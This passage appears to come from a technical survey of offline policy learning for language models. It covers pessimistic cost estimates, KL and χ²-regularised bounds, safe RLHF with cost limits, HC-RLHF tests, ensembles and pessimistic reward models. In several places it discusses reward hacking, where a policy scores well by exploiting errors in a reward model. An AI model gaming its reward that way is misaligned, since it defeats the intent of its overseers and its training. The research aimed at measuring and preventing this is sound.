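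The eluder dimension in the pointwise bound can reflect a real loss. Suppose there are a million equally common contexts, each with a response A that costs 0.5 and a response B that costs 0. π_ref gives each response half the time. F contains c and, for each context, a function that differs from c only by giving B a cost of 1 there. Excluding one of these functions takes about 135 log entries for B in its context, and a log of 10,000 entries will not have that many for any context. Even if f̂ is exactly c, pointwise pessimism therefore gives B a cost of 1 in every context and, at β = 0.1, chooses A more than 99 per cent of the time. A learner using policy-level pessimism almost always chooses B, because no plausible function raises B's average cost by more than one millionth.

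### Why the excess can shrink as 1/n

A policy's excess regularised cost is β times its expected KL divergence from π*. Near π*, this divergence grows with the square of the policy's distance from π*, so small errors in the estimated cost function add very little excess regularised cost.

To make this exact, let f be the cost function that the learner optimises and let Δ = f − c be its error. Let π_γ be the Gibbs policy for c + γΔ, which moves from π* at γ = 0 to π̂ at γ = 1. Differentiating J_β(π_γ) with respect to γ gives γ/β times the variance of Δ under π_γ within each context, averaged over contexts. Integrating gives

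J_β(π̂) − J_β(π*) = (1/β) ∫ γ Var_γ(Δ) dγ ≤ (1/(2β)) · max over γ of E_γ[Δ²],

where γ runs from 0 to 1. If the typical error is 0.02 and β = 0.1, the excess is at most about 0.002. Squared errors shrink as 1/n, so the excess does too. The squared bound improves on the earlier one only when the typical error is below 2β. In the four-response example, the overstatement of about 0.2 was still above 2β = 0.1.

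The difficulty is that the intermediate policies π_γ are unknown, so it seems that the log must cover all of them. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* shows how pessimism removes this requirement. If f is at least as high as c everywhere, Δ is never negative, and increasing γ moves probability away from the responses with the largest Δ. The derivative of E_γ[Δ²] is −Cov_γ(Δ²,Δ)/β, and a non-negative quantity cannot be negatively correlated with its own square. The maximum is therefore at γ = 0, which gives

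J_β(π̂) − J_β(π*) ≤ E_π*[(f − c)²]/(2β).

The paper states this with twice the constant. Since f̄ is at least as high as c, the result also applies to the pointwise rule of Misra and colleagues if the learner computes the Gibbs policy exactly. If costs are between 0 and 1 and C is the largest value of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the excess is then of order C · d_E log(n) log(|F|/δ)/(βn). The 1/√n rate in Theorem 7 therefore comes from its proof rather than the method. The argument doesn't extend to policy-level pessimism because the worst-case function there can be below c for some responses.

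### Upper and lower bounds

The f-divergence paper measures coverage relative to the cost class F. For each pair of functions in F, it divides their squared difference at a point by their mean squared difference under π_ref, and it takes the largest such ratio at each point. The average of this largest ratio over the responses of π* is the coefficient D²_*. For the three emails at β = 0.1, the ratios are 1.4, 3.6 and 50, and D²_* is 3.05.

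The table gives the number of log entries needed for an excess of ε, ignoring constants and most logarithmic factors. N is the covering number of the cost class, S the number of contexts and A the number of responses. "Separate costs" means the learner estimates each cost independently.

| Penalty and cost class | Entries that suffice | Entries that any method needs in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
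| KL(π‖π_ref), general class | D²_* log(N)/(βε) | C log(N) · min{1/(βε), 1/ε²} |
| KL(π‖π_ref), separate costs, large β | SAC/(βε) | SAC/(βε) |
| KL(π‖π_ref), separate costs, small β | SAC/ε² | SAC/ε² |
| KL(π_ref‖π), general class | C · D²_* log(N)/(βε) | no matching bound known |
| KL(π_ref‖π), separate costs | C²SA/(βε) | SA/(βε), with uniform coverage |
| Strongly convex f-divergence | log(N)/(αβε) | log(N)/(αβε) |

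The upper bounds for the two KL penalties require the data to cover only the optimal policy. For a general class with the usual KL penalty, the lower bound on the amount of data has C as a factor. C and D²_* can differ widely, so the upper and lower bounds don't quite match.

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* closes this gap for separate costs, up to logarithmic factors. The rate switches between fast and slow when β is about √(SAC/n). For the three emails at β = 0.1, SAC is 3 × 2.67, or about 8, so the fast rate applies after roughly 800 entries. At β = 0.01, it applies after about 107,000.

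The paper proves the two lower bounds with different hard problems. When β is large, π* spreads its probability over many responses, so the learner must estimate all of their costs. Suppose that π_ref gives A responses equally often and that many of them have costs about √(A/n) above or below 0.5. With only n/A entries for each response, the learner misjudges whether the cost is above or below 0.5 for a substantial share of them. Each mistake makes the learned policy worse by about 1/(βn), which adds up to A/(βn).

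Even when β is small, finding one good response may not be enough. The hard problem here has many equally good responses. If two thirds of the A responses are slightly worse than the rest, π* spreads its probability over the good third, so C is only 3 however large A is. The learner still has to tell good responses from bad using n/A entries for each, and loses about √(A/n).

For the penalty KL(π_ref‖π), *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* gives the first bounds of order 1/ε. The intermediate-policy argument fails for this penalty, because the quantity that has to decrease with γ can also increase. The paper uses convex duality instead and shows that, for a pessimistic cost function f, the excess is at most

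(2/β) · E_π*[(π*/π_ref)(f − c)²].

The extra factor π*/π_ref explains the additional C in the table. It is unknown whether this factor is necessary, because the lower bound uses a π_ref that makes all responses equally likely.

Coverage can also be much worse under this penalty. In the example of one excellent response among many bad ones, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the excellent response about 90 per cent of the time, however rare it is under π_ref. If π_ref gives it once in 100 million rounds, C is about 90 million, whereas the usual KL penalty keeps C below about 22,000.

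### When pessimism is unnecessary

A learner can use f̂ directly and still have a 1/n guarantee if the log covers all policies. The f-divergence paper cites an earlier bound of this kind, in which the largest ratio over all points replaces the average D²_*. For the three emails, this raises the coefficient from 3.05 to 50. The extra data goes towards estimating the cost of the bulleted email, which π* almost never sends. For text, where most responses have a tiny probability, the coefficient is useful only if the cost class closely links the costs of rare responses to those of common ones.

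Without any coverage assumption, the limit on how far a Gibbs policy can move still gives a guarantee. For costs between 0 and 1, that limit is a factor of exp(1/β), and combining it with the least-squares error bound gives

J_β(π̂) − J_β(π*) ≤ (14/3) · exp(1/β) · log(|F|/δ)/(βn).

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* lists a published result of the same form for preference data. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.1 takes about 2,100 entries at β = 1 but 173 million at β = 0.1. Even at β = 1, 2,100 entries are too few to guarantee an improvement on the reference policy for the three emails, which is already within 0.005 of the optimum. That guarantee takes about 41,000 entries.

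A stronger penalty removes both pessimism and coverage from the bound. An f-divergence averages a convex function of π/π_ref over the responses of π_ref, and α in the table measures how strongly that function curves. (This function is unrelated to the candidate cost functions.) The function (t − 1)²/2 has α = 1 and gives half the χ²-divergence. Let π̂ and π* now be the optimal policies for f̂ and c under this penalty, and define their distance s in a single context by

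s² = Σ_y (π̂(y) − π*(y))²/π_ref(y).

Because the penalty is quadratic, π̂ beats π* by at least βs²/2 when f̂ supplies the costs. Replacing f̂ with c changes the comparison by at most s√(E_ref[(f̂ − c)²]), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The excess is therefore at most

s√(E_ref[(f̂ − c)²]) − βs²/2 ≤ E_ref[(f̂ − c)²]/(2β).

Averaging over contexts gives the same bound in general. Its right-hand side is an error under π_ref, and least squares controls that error directly. With β = 0.1 and the same million candidates, about 7,800 entries are enough for an excess of 0.1.

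*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* tests both penalties in simulations with two responses, with linear rewards, and with images of handwritten digits. In the two-response simulations, the excess falls roughly as 1/n under both penalties. Under the KL penalty, the excess also depends on how well π_ref covers the optimal policy, while under the χ² penalty, the curves for different reference policies nearly coincide once the log is large enough.

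The χ² guarantee needs less data partly because it compares π̂ with a more cautious policy. In the example where π_ref gives the one excellent response once in 22,000 rounds, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives it half the time under the KL penalty but only 0.05 per cent of the time under the χ² penalty. A learner can match the χ² optimum with little information about this response, but it will gain almost nothing from the response.

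## When cost is a limit the policy must respect

So far the learner has tried to make the cost as low as possible. Many systems have a different goal and only need to keep the cost under a limit. A writing assistant, for example, might aim for helpful drafts, while the cost measures how much confidential information a draft reveals. Let r(x,y) be the reward of a response, here its helpfulness, and let τ be the limit. The problem is now to

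maximise E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E_π[c(x,y)] ≤ τ.

The learner doesn't know c, so the robust version applies the limit to every function in the confidence set:

max over f in F̂ of E_π[f(x,y)] ≤ τ.

If F̂ contains c, the policy's true expected cost is one of the values over which the maximum is taken, so any policy that passes this test also meets the true limit. The probability that F̂ does not contain c is at most δ, however many policies the learner tries, so the learner can use the same log to search for a policy and to test it.

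### Which policies pass

The four-response example had 1,000 log entries and a radius of R = 4. Users happened to leave response D untouched both times it appeared, so its estimated cost was 0, although its true cost is 0.8. The table shows the results of the robust test for the earlier policies.

| Policy | Estimated cost | Highest plausible cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.440 | 0.503 | 0.441 |
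| Plug-in | 0.105 | 0.680 | 0.513 |
| Pointwise pessimism | 0.277 | 0.415 | 0.277 |
| Policy-level pessimism | 0.322 | 0.425 | 0.336 |

Suppose the limit is 0.45. A learner that checks only the estimated cost would accept the plug-in policy, whose true cost exceeds the limit. The robust test rejects that policy and accepts both pessimistic policies. It also rejects the reference policy, whose true cost is just below the limit, because 1,000 entries are too few to establish that the policy meets the limit.

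The reference policy needs only a small margin, and its size doesn't depend on the details of the cost class. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every f in F̂ satisfies

(1/n) Σ_i (f(x_i,y_i) − f̂(x_i,y_i)) ≤ √((1/n) Σ_i (f(x_i,y_i) − f̂(x_i,y_i))²) ≤ √(R/n).

The logged responses are a sample of what π_ref produces, so the highest plausible cost of π_ref exceeds its estimated cost by about √(R/n), plus a sampling error of similar order. In the example, R = 4 and n = 1000, so √(R/n) is about 0.063. If the estimate of its cost were exact, the reference policy would pass with about 52,000 entries.

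Other policies need larger margins than the reference policy. When each response has its own cost, the margin is about √(R C^π/n), so a policy with a coverage coefficient C^π of 9 needs three times the reference policy's margin. Even if the cost of π_ref is above the limit, another policy can pass if the log contains enough low-cost responses. Sometimes no policy passes, and the owner has to collect more data, relax the limit or use a response already known to be safe.

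### How much reward the caution costs

The best policy within the true limit, π*, often uses the whole allowance. Its true cost is then τ, and it usually fails the robust test. To see how much reward this costs, let W be the amount by which the highest plausible cost of π* exceeds its true cost. Suppose that some other policy π₀ passes with room to spare, with a highest plausible cost of at most τ − Δ. A policy that follows π₀ with probability w and π* otherwise has a highest plausible cost of at most

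(1 − w)(τ + W) + w(τ − Δ),

which is at most τ when w = W/(W + Δ). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this mixture has at most W/(W + Δ) less reward than π*. With W = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.2 when Δ is 0.2, but it can reach 0.71 when Δ is 0.02. The same uncertainty about cost is therefore much more expensive when even the safest available policy is close to the limit.

This argument shows only that a good policy passes. The learner still has to find it, and if the learner estimates rewards from the same log, the optimizer's curse applies again. Among the policies that pass, the one with the highest estimated reward may be the one whose reward is most overestimated, so it could be safe but not very helpful.

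*Doubly Pessimistic Algorithms for Strictly Safe Off-Policy Optimization*, a 2021 workshop paper by Amani and Yang, applies pessimism to both cost and value. Its method, Safe-DPVI, handles tasks with H steps and requires the expected cost to stay within τ in every state and at every step. The method first adds an uncertainty term to each estimated cost and keeps the action distributions whose average inflated cost is at most τ. At each step, it then picks the remaining distribution with the highest pessimistic value, following the rule of Jin and colleagues.

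Safe-DPVI also needs a known safe policy with known costs, which guarantees that the set of permitted policies is never empty. This could be a company's current strategy, and it need not be the policy that produced the log. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the chosen policy is safe, and its loss of reward is at most α times the average uncertainty, summed over the steps. Here

α = 2 + 2H/Δ,

where Δ is the smallest gap between the limit and the known safe policy's cost. Without a limit, the corresponding bound by Jin and colleagues has a factor of 2. For a single step with Δ = 0.2, the factor rises to 12. The log also has to cover two policies, the best safe one and the known safe one, because the bound uses whichever has the larger average uncertainty.

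### Lagrangian methods

It is difficult to impose a hard limit while training a language model, so most methods move the limit into the objective:

L(π,λ) = E_π[r(x,y) − λ(c(x,y) − τ)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets how much each unit of cost subtracts from the reward. For a fixed λ, this is the KL-regularised problem with r − λc as the reward. Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known method of this kind for language models. As Du and colleagues describe it, Safe RLHF fits a reward model to comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model to comparisons of harmfulness. It then alternates between improving the policy for the current λ with a reinforcement learning algorithm and adjusting λ, which rises if the policy's estimated cost is above the limit and falls if it is below.

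These updates control the average cost over training. Suppose that round k adds ηv_k to λ, where v_k is the current policy's cost minus τ, and that λ is reset to 0 whenever it would become negative. After K rounds,

η(v_1 + … + v_K) ≤ λ_{K+1} − λ_1.

If λ never exceeds some number Λ, the average violation is at most Λ/(ηK), where η is the step size. If η is of order 1/√K, this bound shrinks as 1/√K, but the cost of any single policy can still be far above the limit.

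For example, suppose there is no KL penalty, a useful answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, a refusal has a reward and cost of 0, and the cost limit is 0.3. If λ is below 1, the best policy always answers, and if λ is above 1, it always refuses. As λ moves back and forth around 1, the learner answers in about 30 per cent of rounds, so the average cost is about 0.3, as required. But each individual policy either always answers and breaks the limit, or always refuses and earns no reward.

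Averaging the policies would solve this, but Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that one cannot average the parameters of a large model. The primal-dual DPO method of Du and colleagues instead returns one of its K trained models at random. Assuming that some policy is strictly below the limit, they bound the violation by a term of order 1/√K plus estimation errors. This bound can approach zero, but it doesn't guarantee that the limit holds. It also depends on how well the comparison data cover both the best policy and all K models, because the method is not pessimistic about costs. Their theorem requires human labels in every round, which are expensive, so in their experiments Du and colleagues either fix λ or update it with a cost model.

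Averaging is needed because the updates alternate, so a different way of solving the same problem can avoid it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for fixed reward and cost models. For each λ, the best policy is the Gibbs policy for r − λc. Its expected cost falls as λ rises, at a rate equal to the variance of the cost within each context, averaged over contexts and divided by β. A binary search can therefore find the λ at which the expected cost is exactly τ, unless λ = 0 already meets the limit. In the example, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that answers half the time, the Gibbs policy at λ ≈ 1.08 answers 30 per cent of the time, with no averaging.

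Pandit and colleagues avoid the search by charging only for violations, with a fixed weight λ:

maximise E_π[r(x,y)] − λ max(E_π[c(x,y)] − τ, 0).

In the example, any λ above 1 again gives a policy that answers 30 per cent of the time. In general, the chosen policy must score at least as well as π*, which incurs no penalty, so the chosen policy's penalty cannot exceed its gain in reward over π*. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the violation is therefore at most R_max/λ. Pandit and colleagues state this bound for rewards between −R_max and R_max, but the gain can then reach 2R_max, so λ must be twice as large to guarantee the same bound. In practice they use a moderate λ, which leaves room for a larger violation than the theorem would ideally allow.

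All of these methods replace c with a learned cost model. None of them uses the highest cost over F̂ instead, though they could.

### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds statistical tests to Safe RLHF. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains a candidate model on one part of the prompts and checks its safety on the rest. If the candidate fails, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the user can keep the old model.

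In training, HC-RLHF tightens the limit by adding a multiple of the standard deviation of the costs:

average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ τ.

The factor K is included because the average over a small training batch is noisy and a model trained repeatedly on the same prompts tends to look safer on them than it is. K is the sum of four times the usual one-sided t-test margin for one batch and twice the margin for the safety set. Chittepu and colleagues chose these multiples because they balanced safety and helpfulness well in experiments.

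In the safety test, the candidate writes responses to m held-out prompts and the cost model scores them. HC-RLHF returns the candidate if

average score + t × (standard deviation)/√m ≤ τ,

where t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t-distribution. (The printed algorithm omits τ and compares the bound with 0.) If the average score is normally distributed, the probability of returning a model whose expected score exceeds τ is at most δ. For costs with known bounds, Hoeffding's inequality can replace the normal assumption. The guarantee also requires that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the safety set.

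The experiments used δ = 0.1, a safety set of 4,000 prompts and three small language models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. The baseline, Safe RLHF, used the same reward and cost models as HC-RLHF. When scored with those models, 97 to 99 per cent of HC-RLHF's responses were safe. Where both methods gave a safe response, HC-RLHF's had the higher reward in 70 per cent of cases for LLaMA3.2-3B and 92 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B.

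Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini compare the responses. The table gives the results for HC-RLHF against Safe RLHF as percentages. The overall scores are for prompts from eight risk categories, such as crime and privacy, and the other scores are for 100 random test prompts.

| Model | Criterion | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Overall | 28 | 55 | 17 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
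| LLaMA3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Overall | 35 | 45 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

HC-RLHF leads on every criterion, but the evidence that it is more harmless is weak. If the two methods were equally harmless, a lead at least as large as 46 to 29 would occur about 6 per cent of the time, and one at least as large as 49 to 33 about 10 per cent of the time.

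The stricter training limit may also explain much of the difference. Training used four GPUs with 32 responses on each. If a batch is all 128 responses, K is about 0.5, while the margin in the safety test is only 0.02 standard deviations. HC-RLHF therefore trains against a much lower limit than the baseline, so the comparison doesn't show whether Safe RLHF would do as well with an equally low limit.

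Chittepu and colleagues ran two further experiments to test the guarantee itself. In the first, they ran HC-RLHF 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, and it never returned a model above the limit. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be about 4 per cent. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show that the test can catch an unsafe model.

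In the second, they varied the limit for LLaMA3.2-3B, with one run per setting. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the learned cost model's average score, so it covers only sampling error in that average, not errors in the model. Training makes this omission more serious, because it favours responses whose cost the model underestimates, and the same model then scores the responses to the held-out prompts.

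The plug-in policy in the four-response example would easily pass such a test. With 4,000 test responses scored by f̂, the upper bound would be about 0.108, but the true cost is 0.513. More test prompts would only bring the bound closer to 0.105. The robust test gives 0.680 because it accounts for other cost functions that fit the log.

Another difficulty is that HC-RLHF fits its cost model only to comparisons, which determine only differences in cost. A limit of 0 therefore has no fixed meaning, and neither does the share of responses that count as safe. HC-RLHF leaves out the loss terms that Safe RLHF adds to push the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down.

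Pandit and colleagues argue that these extra terms are too weak anyway, because k responses to a prompt yield k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels. In one of their examples, Safe RLHF's cost model scored a reply as unsafe even though it advised the user to call a locksmith instead of picking a lock. They train a classifier directly on safe and unsafe labels, which gives the score an absolute meaning, though it can still be wrong.

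A held-out test can cover these errors if people measure the costs of the new model's responses. With costs between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.04 for 1,000 reviewed responses. Unlike the robust test, this test needs new labels but does not rely on realizability or any other assumption about the cost class. If a team keeps retraining until a model passes on the same reviewed prompts, its chance of accepting an unsafe model grows with every attempt. The robust test avoids this problem because its guarantee covers all policies at once.

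### Averages, rounds and single outcomes

All the limits above, except the one in Safe-DPVI, apply to an average over contexts. A policy can then make up for high costs on one kind of request with low costs on another. Stricter limits apply to each context or to each outcome:

| Limit | Condition | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Average | E_π[c(x,y)] ≤ τ over all contexts | High expected cost in some contexts |
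| Per round | E_π[c(x,y)] ≤ τ in every context | High cost for some responses or users |
| Realised cost | Probability that c_i ≤ τ is at least 1 − δ in each round | Occasional high costs, up to a share δ |

With a limit of 0.3, for example, a policy that costs 0.05 on half of all requests and 0.55 on the other half meets the average limit but not the per-round limit.

#### A limit in every round

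*Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2026) applies the robust test separately in each context. The learner collects its own data, and after every round it refits the cost function and rebuilds the confidence set from all observed costs. It then chooses only among action distributions whose highest plausible cost in the current context is at most τ.

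The reference policy's margin of √(R/n) no longer applies, because that margin limits only the average error over all logged contexts. For a new kind of request, the confidence set may allow almost any cost. Hu and colleagues therefore assume a known safe action, with the same known cost c₀ < τ in every context. Suppose refusing costs 0 and the limit is 0.1. If an untested answer could cost up to 1, the learner may give it with probability 0.1 and refuse otherwise. Once the data lower the answer's highest plausible cost to 0.2, the learner may give it half the time.

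Safe-DPVI is cautious about reward, but this learner is optimistic because trying promising actions gives it new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it uses meets the limit in every context, starting from the first round. Over T rounds, its total reward loss relative to the best permitted policy is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The part of the loss due to uncertain costs is inversely proportional to τ − c₀.

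The loss bound requires a cost class that contains every average of its members and has small covering numbers. Small covering numbers alone are not enough. Hu and colleagues construct a class that has them but for which no such bound is possible, even when the regression makes no error on the observed data.

Even a per-round limit allows risky answers. In the example, the policy gives an answer with a cost of 0.2 half the time, although the limit is 0.1. An answer that users usually accept can also go badly wrong for a few of them.

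#### A limit on realised costs

Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit each realised cost. Their model suits decisions such as drug dosage. The learner picks a dose a between 0 and 1, and the observed cost is

g(a) · (c(x) + noise),

where g is a known increasing function with g(0) = 0. A higher dose thus raises both the expected cost and its variability. If κ measures the spread of the noise (its sub-Gaussian parameter), the realised cost stays within τ with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

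g(a) · (c(x) + κ√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

When c(x) is unknown, the learner uses its highest plausible value, and a separate failure probability accounts for the chance that the confidence set does not contain the true cost function. For example, suppose the learner knows that c(x) = 0.5, with κ = 0.1, τ = 0.4 and δ = 0.01. A limit on the expected cost allows g(a) = 0.8, but with symmetric noise the realised cost then exceeds 0.4 about half the time. The stricter limit, on the realised cost, allows g(a) = 0.50.

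The method needs no separate assumption of a safe action, because a dose of zero always costs nothing, but the learner must know g and a bound on the noise. For costs and rewards linear in d features, the loss over T rounds is of order d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. For more general classes, the bound on the loss depends on the eluder dimension.

Dragazis and Pacchiano compared their method with one that limits only the expected cost. Across ten values of τ, the realised cost exceeded the limit in 0.02 per cent of rounds with their method and in 13 to 24 per cent with the other method. They also tested their method on data from ageing batteries, with the charging current as the dose and the temperature as the cost. They fitted linear functions to half of this data and treated them as the true functions, so realizability held by construction.

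A text response has no dose to reduce, but one can still limit how often its realised cost exceeds τ. This is done by redefining the cost as 1 when the logged cost exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. The expected new cost is the probability of exceeding τ, so the robust test applies with threshold δ. A small δ requires a lot of data. With a million candidates and R = 134, even the reference policy's margin takes about 1.3 million entries to fall to 0.01.

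Checking one finished policy takes far fewer measurements. If reviewers measure the costs of 300 randomly chosen responses and find none above the limit, they can be 95 per cent confident that the policy exceeds it on fewer than 1 per cent of requests. This rate is an average over contexts, so the policy could still exceed the limit every time on a rare kind of request.

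## Computing the robust policy, and what experiments show

Misra and colleagues use the pessimistic cost function f̄ in their analysis, but they say it is generally impractical to compute and do not test the resulting policy. The experimental evidence comes from approximations to f̄, mostly tested on rewards learned from preferences, and from other ways of using the same edit logs.

### Why the exact maximum is hard to compute

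To find f̄(x,y) for one response, we search the weights of a neural network for those that give this response the highest cost while staying within the radius R of f̂ on the log. Each response needs its own search. Suppose policy training uses 10,000 prompts with eight sampled responses each, and every search takes 100 gradient steps, each over the full log of 20,000 entries. The searches would process 160 billion entries in total, while an ordinary fit goes through the log a few times.

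Gradient ascent on a neural network may also stop at a local maximum and return a cost below f̄. The guarantee requires a cost function that is at least as high as the true one, so it may not hold if the search is incomplete.

Even a perfect search might not help much, because a large network can often raise the cost of one unlogged response to c_max while barely changing its output on the log. In that case f̄ equals c_max for almost every response outside the log and cannot be used to rank those responses. A useful approximation therefore has to restrict the cost functions as well as speed up the search.

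### Uncertainty in the last layer

One restriction is to freeze every layer of the network except the last. The frozen layers turn each context and response into a list of d features φ(x,y), and the last layer takes their weighted sum, using d weights. The cost class is then linear, and its confidence set is the ellipsoid described earlier. After inverting the feature matrix Σ once, we can find a response's highest plausible cost with one pass through the network and one matrix multiplication.

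The ellipsoid contains only functions that use the frozen features. If the network gives a misleading draft nearly the same features as a good one, the width will be nearly the same for both. The theoretical radius is also too large to be useful at this scale. With 4,096 features, as in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 20,000 log entries, Foster and Rakhlin's radius for linear functions gives a typical margin of more than 500, although costs never exceed 1. In practice one has to tune a much smaller multiplier, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

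*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty for reward models from the ellipsoid's width. It computes Σ from the responses of the fine-tuned starting model and subtracts a reference vector from the features before measuring the width. If the reference vector is the average of the features, the squared width in the earlier email-length example falls from (1 + z²)/n to z²/n. The penalty then excludes uncertainty about the overall level of costs, which does not affect the Gibbs policy. The paper uses this derivation to explain why its regulariser reduces reward hacking, in which a policy scores well by exploiting errors in the reward model.

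A Bayesian last layer leads to a different penalty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, describe uncertainty about a reward by a probability distribution p. In terms of costs, an adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q but pays β KL(Q‖p) for doing so. The worst case is

β log E_p[exp(c/β)],

which equals μ + σ²/(2β) if p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². Hahami and colleagues set β to the weight on the policy's KL penalty for simplicity, though the two weights play different roles and need not be equal.

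In the four-response example, with a flat prior and a noise variance of 0.25 (the largest possible for costs between 0 and 1), σ² is 0.25/N for a response with N entries. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 2.5/N, which adds 0.026 to the cost of C and 1.25 to the cost of D. The resulting policy gives C 91 per cent of the time and has a true expected cost of 0.22, compared with 0.28 for pointwise pessimism.

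The smaller margins allow this improvement, but they are no longer reliable upper limits. With that much noise, the average of 98 observed costs would fall more than 0.026 below the true cost about three times in ten. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, so how well the rule works on language models is not yet known.

### Ensembles of cost models

An ensemble replaces the confidence set with K separately trained models. The learner can use the models' average cost estimate, their highest estimate, or the average plus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules follow from one formula. The average is the limit for large β, the highest estimate is the limit for small β, and the variance rule is the Gaussian case.

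The Gaussian rule can fail badly when the models' estimates form separate groups. For example, if eight of ten models estimate a cost of 0.1 and the other two estimate 0.9, the average is 0.26.

| β | Exact formula | Gaussian rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 1.40 |

At β = 0.05, the Gaussian rule gives a cost above every model's estimate. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models, and with five its relative error is about 71 per cent. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian rule for small ensembles because estimates of the higher-order terms would be even less accurate.

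A more basic problem is that models trained on the same log can make the same mistake. In the four-response example, D appears twice, each time with a cost of 0. Suppose each model trains on a sample of 1,000 entries drawn from the log with replacement. About 86 per cent of the samples include D, always with a cost of 0, so there is reason to estimate a higher cost only if the sample omits D. With five models, the chance that all their samples include D is about 48 per cent. All five may then estimate D's cost as 0, whereas the confidence set allows a cost of 1.

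*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) likewise states that, for rewards, taking the lowest estimate across models protects the learner if at least one model does not overestimate, but that this rule can be conservative enough to hurt performance. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) summarizes the ensemble experiments of 2023 and 2024 as showing that ensembles slow reward hacking but do not prevent it.

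The members can also be policies. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies on preference data. Each policy π_ℓ implies a reward of β log(π_ℓ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), up to a constant for each context, and the method uses the lowest of these rewards. Once the constants match, the Gibbs policy for this reward gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability any member gives it, so no further training is needed. The method matches the constants by averaging over held-out responses to the same context. A log of user edits rarely contains two responses to one context, so this step would need a substitute.

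Another source of uncertainty estimates is a language model's answers to prompts, which *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses as an alternative to ensembles.

### Training the cost model against the policy

Policy-level pessimism needs only one worst-case cost function for the whole policy, so a learner can train the policy and the cost model against each other. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this with rewards and preference data. Their method, PET, solves

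min over r of { max over π of (E_π[r] − E_ref[r]) + w · L(r) },

where L(r) is the reward model's prediction loss on the logged preferences and w is a fixed weight. A reward model can lower the policy's score only by fitting the preferences less well. The loss term thus replaces the hard limit R with a charge for disagreeing with the data. For logged costs, the squared error could take its place.

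At each step, PET samples several responses to a prompt from a base model and picks the one with the highest reward. It then adjusts the reward model to lower that response's reward relative to a reference response while keeping the prediction loss small. Choosing among sampled responses avoids training a new policy after every change to the reward model.

Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any other pick-the-best policy that the data cover. The proof assumes the min-max problem is solved exactly, which gradient descent on a neural network doesn't guarantee. For rewards between −B and B, the bound contains the factor (1 + exp(B))², which is about 22,000 at B = 5. That factor comes from the preference model and would not arise with least squares.

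In the main experiments on PET, 1-billion-parameter Pythia models summarised posts, and a larger language model compared the summaries with human ones. When the policy picked the best of 16 samples, PET raised the win rate from 28.4 to 38.2 per cent. With 128 samples, the gain was only 2.6 points, from 34.2 to 36.8. The ordinary reward model's win rate didn't fall as the number of samples grew, so this test provides little evidence about whether PET prevents reward hacking.

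PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, optimized the policy more strongly against the reward models. The table gives win rates, with each policy's KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward model produced a very poor policy, while PET produced a good one far from the reference. But PET's best result is only 0.6 points above ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, and Xu and colleagues give no error bars, so pessimism replaced the penalty in this experiment without clearly improving on it. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, PET led by more, scoring 98.3 against 91.8 for ordinary PPO and 95.0 for DPO. The theorem doesn't cover either PPO result, because it applies only to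 policies that pick the best of several samples.

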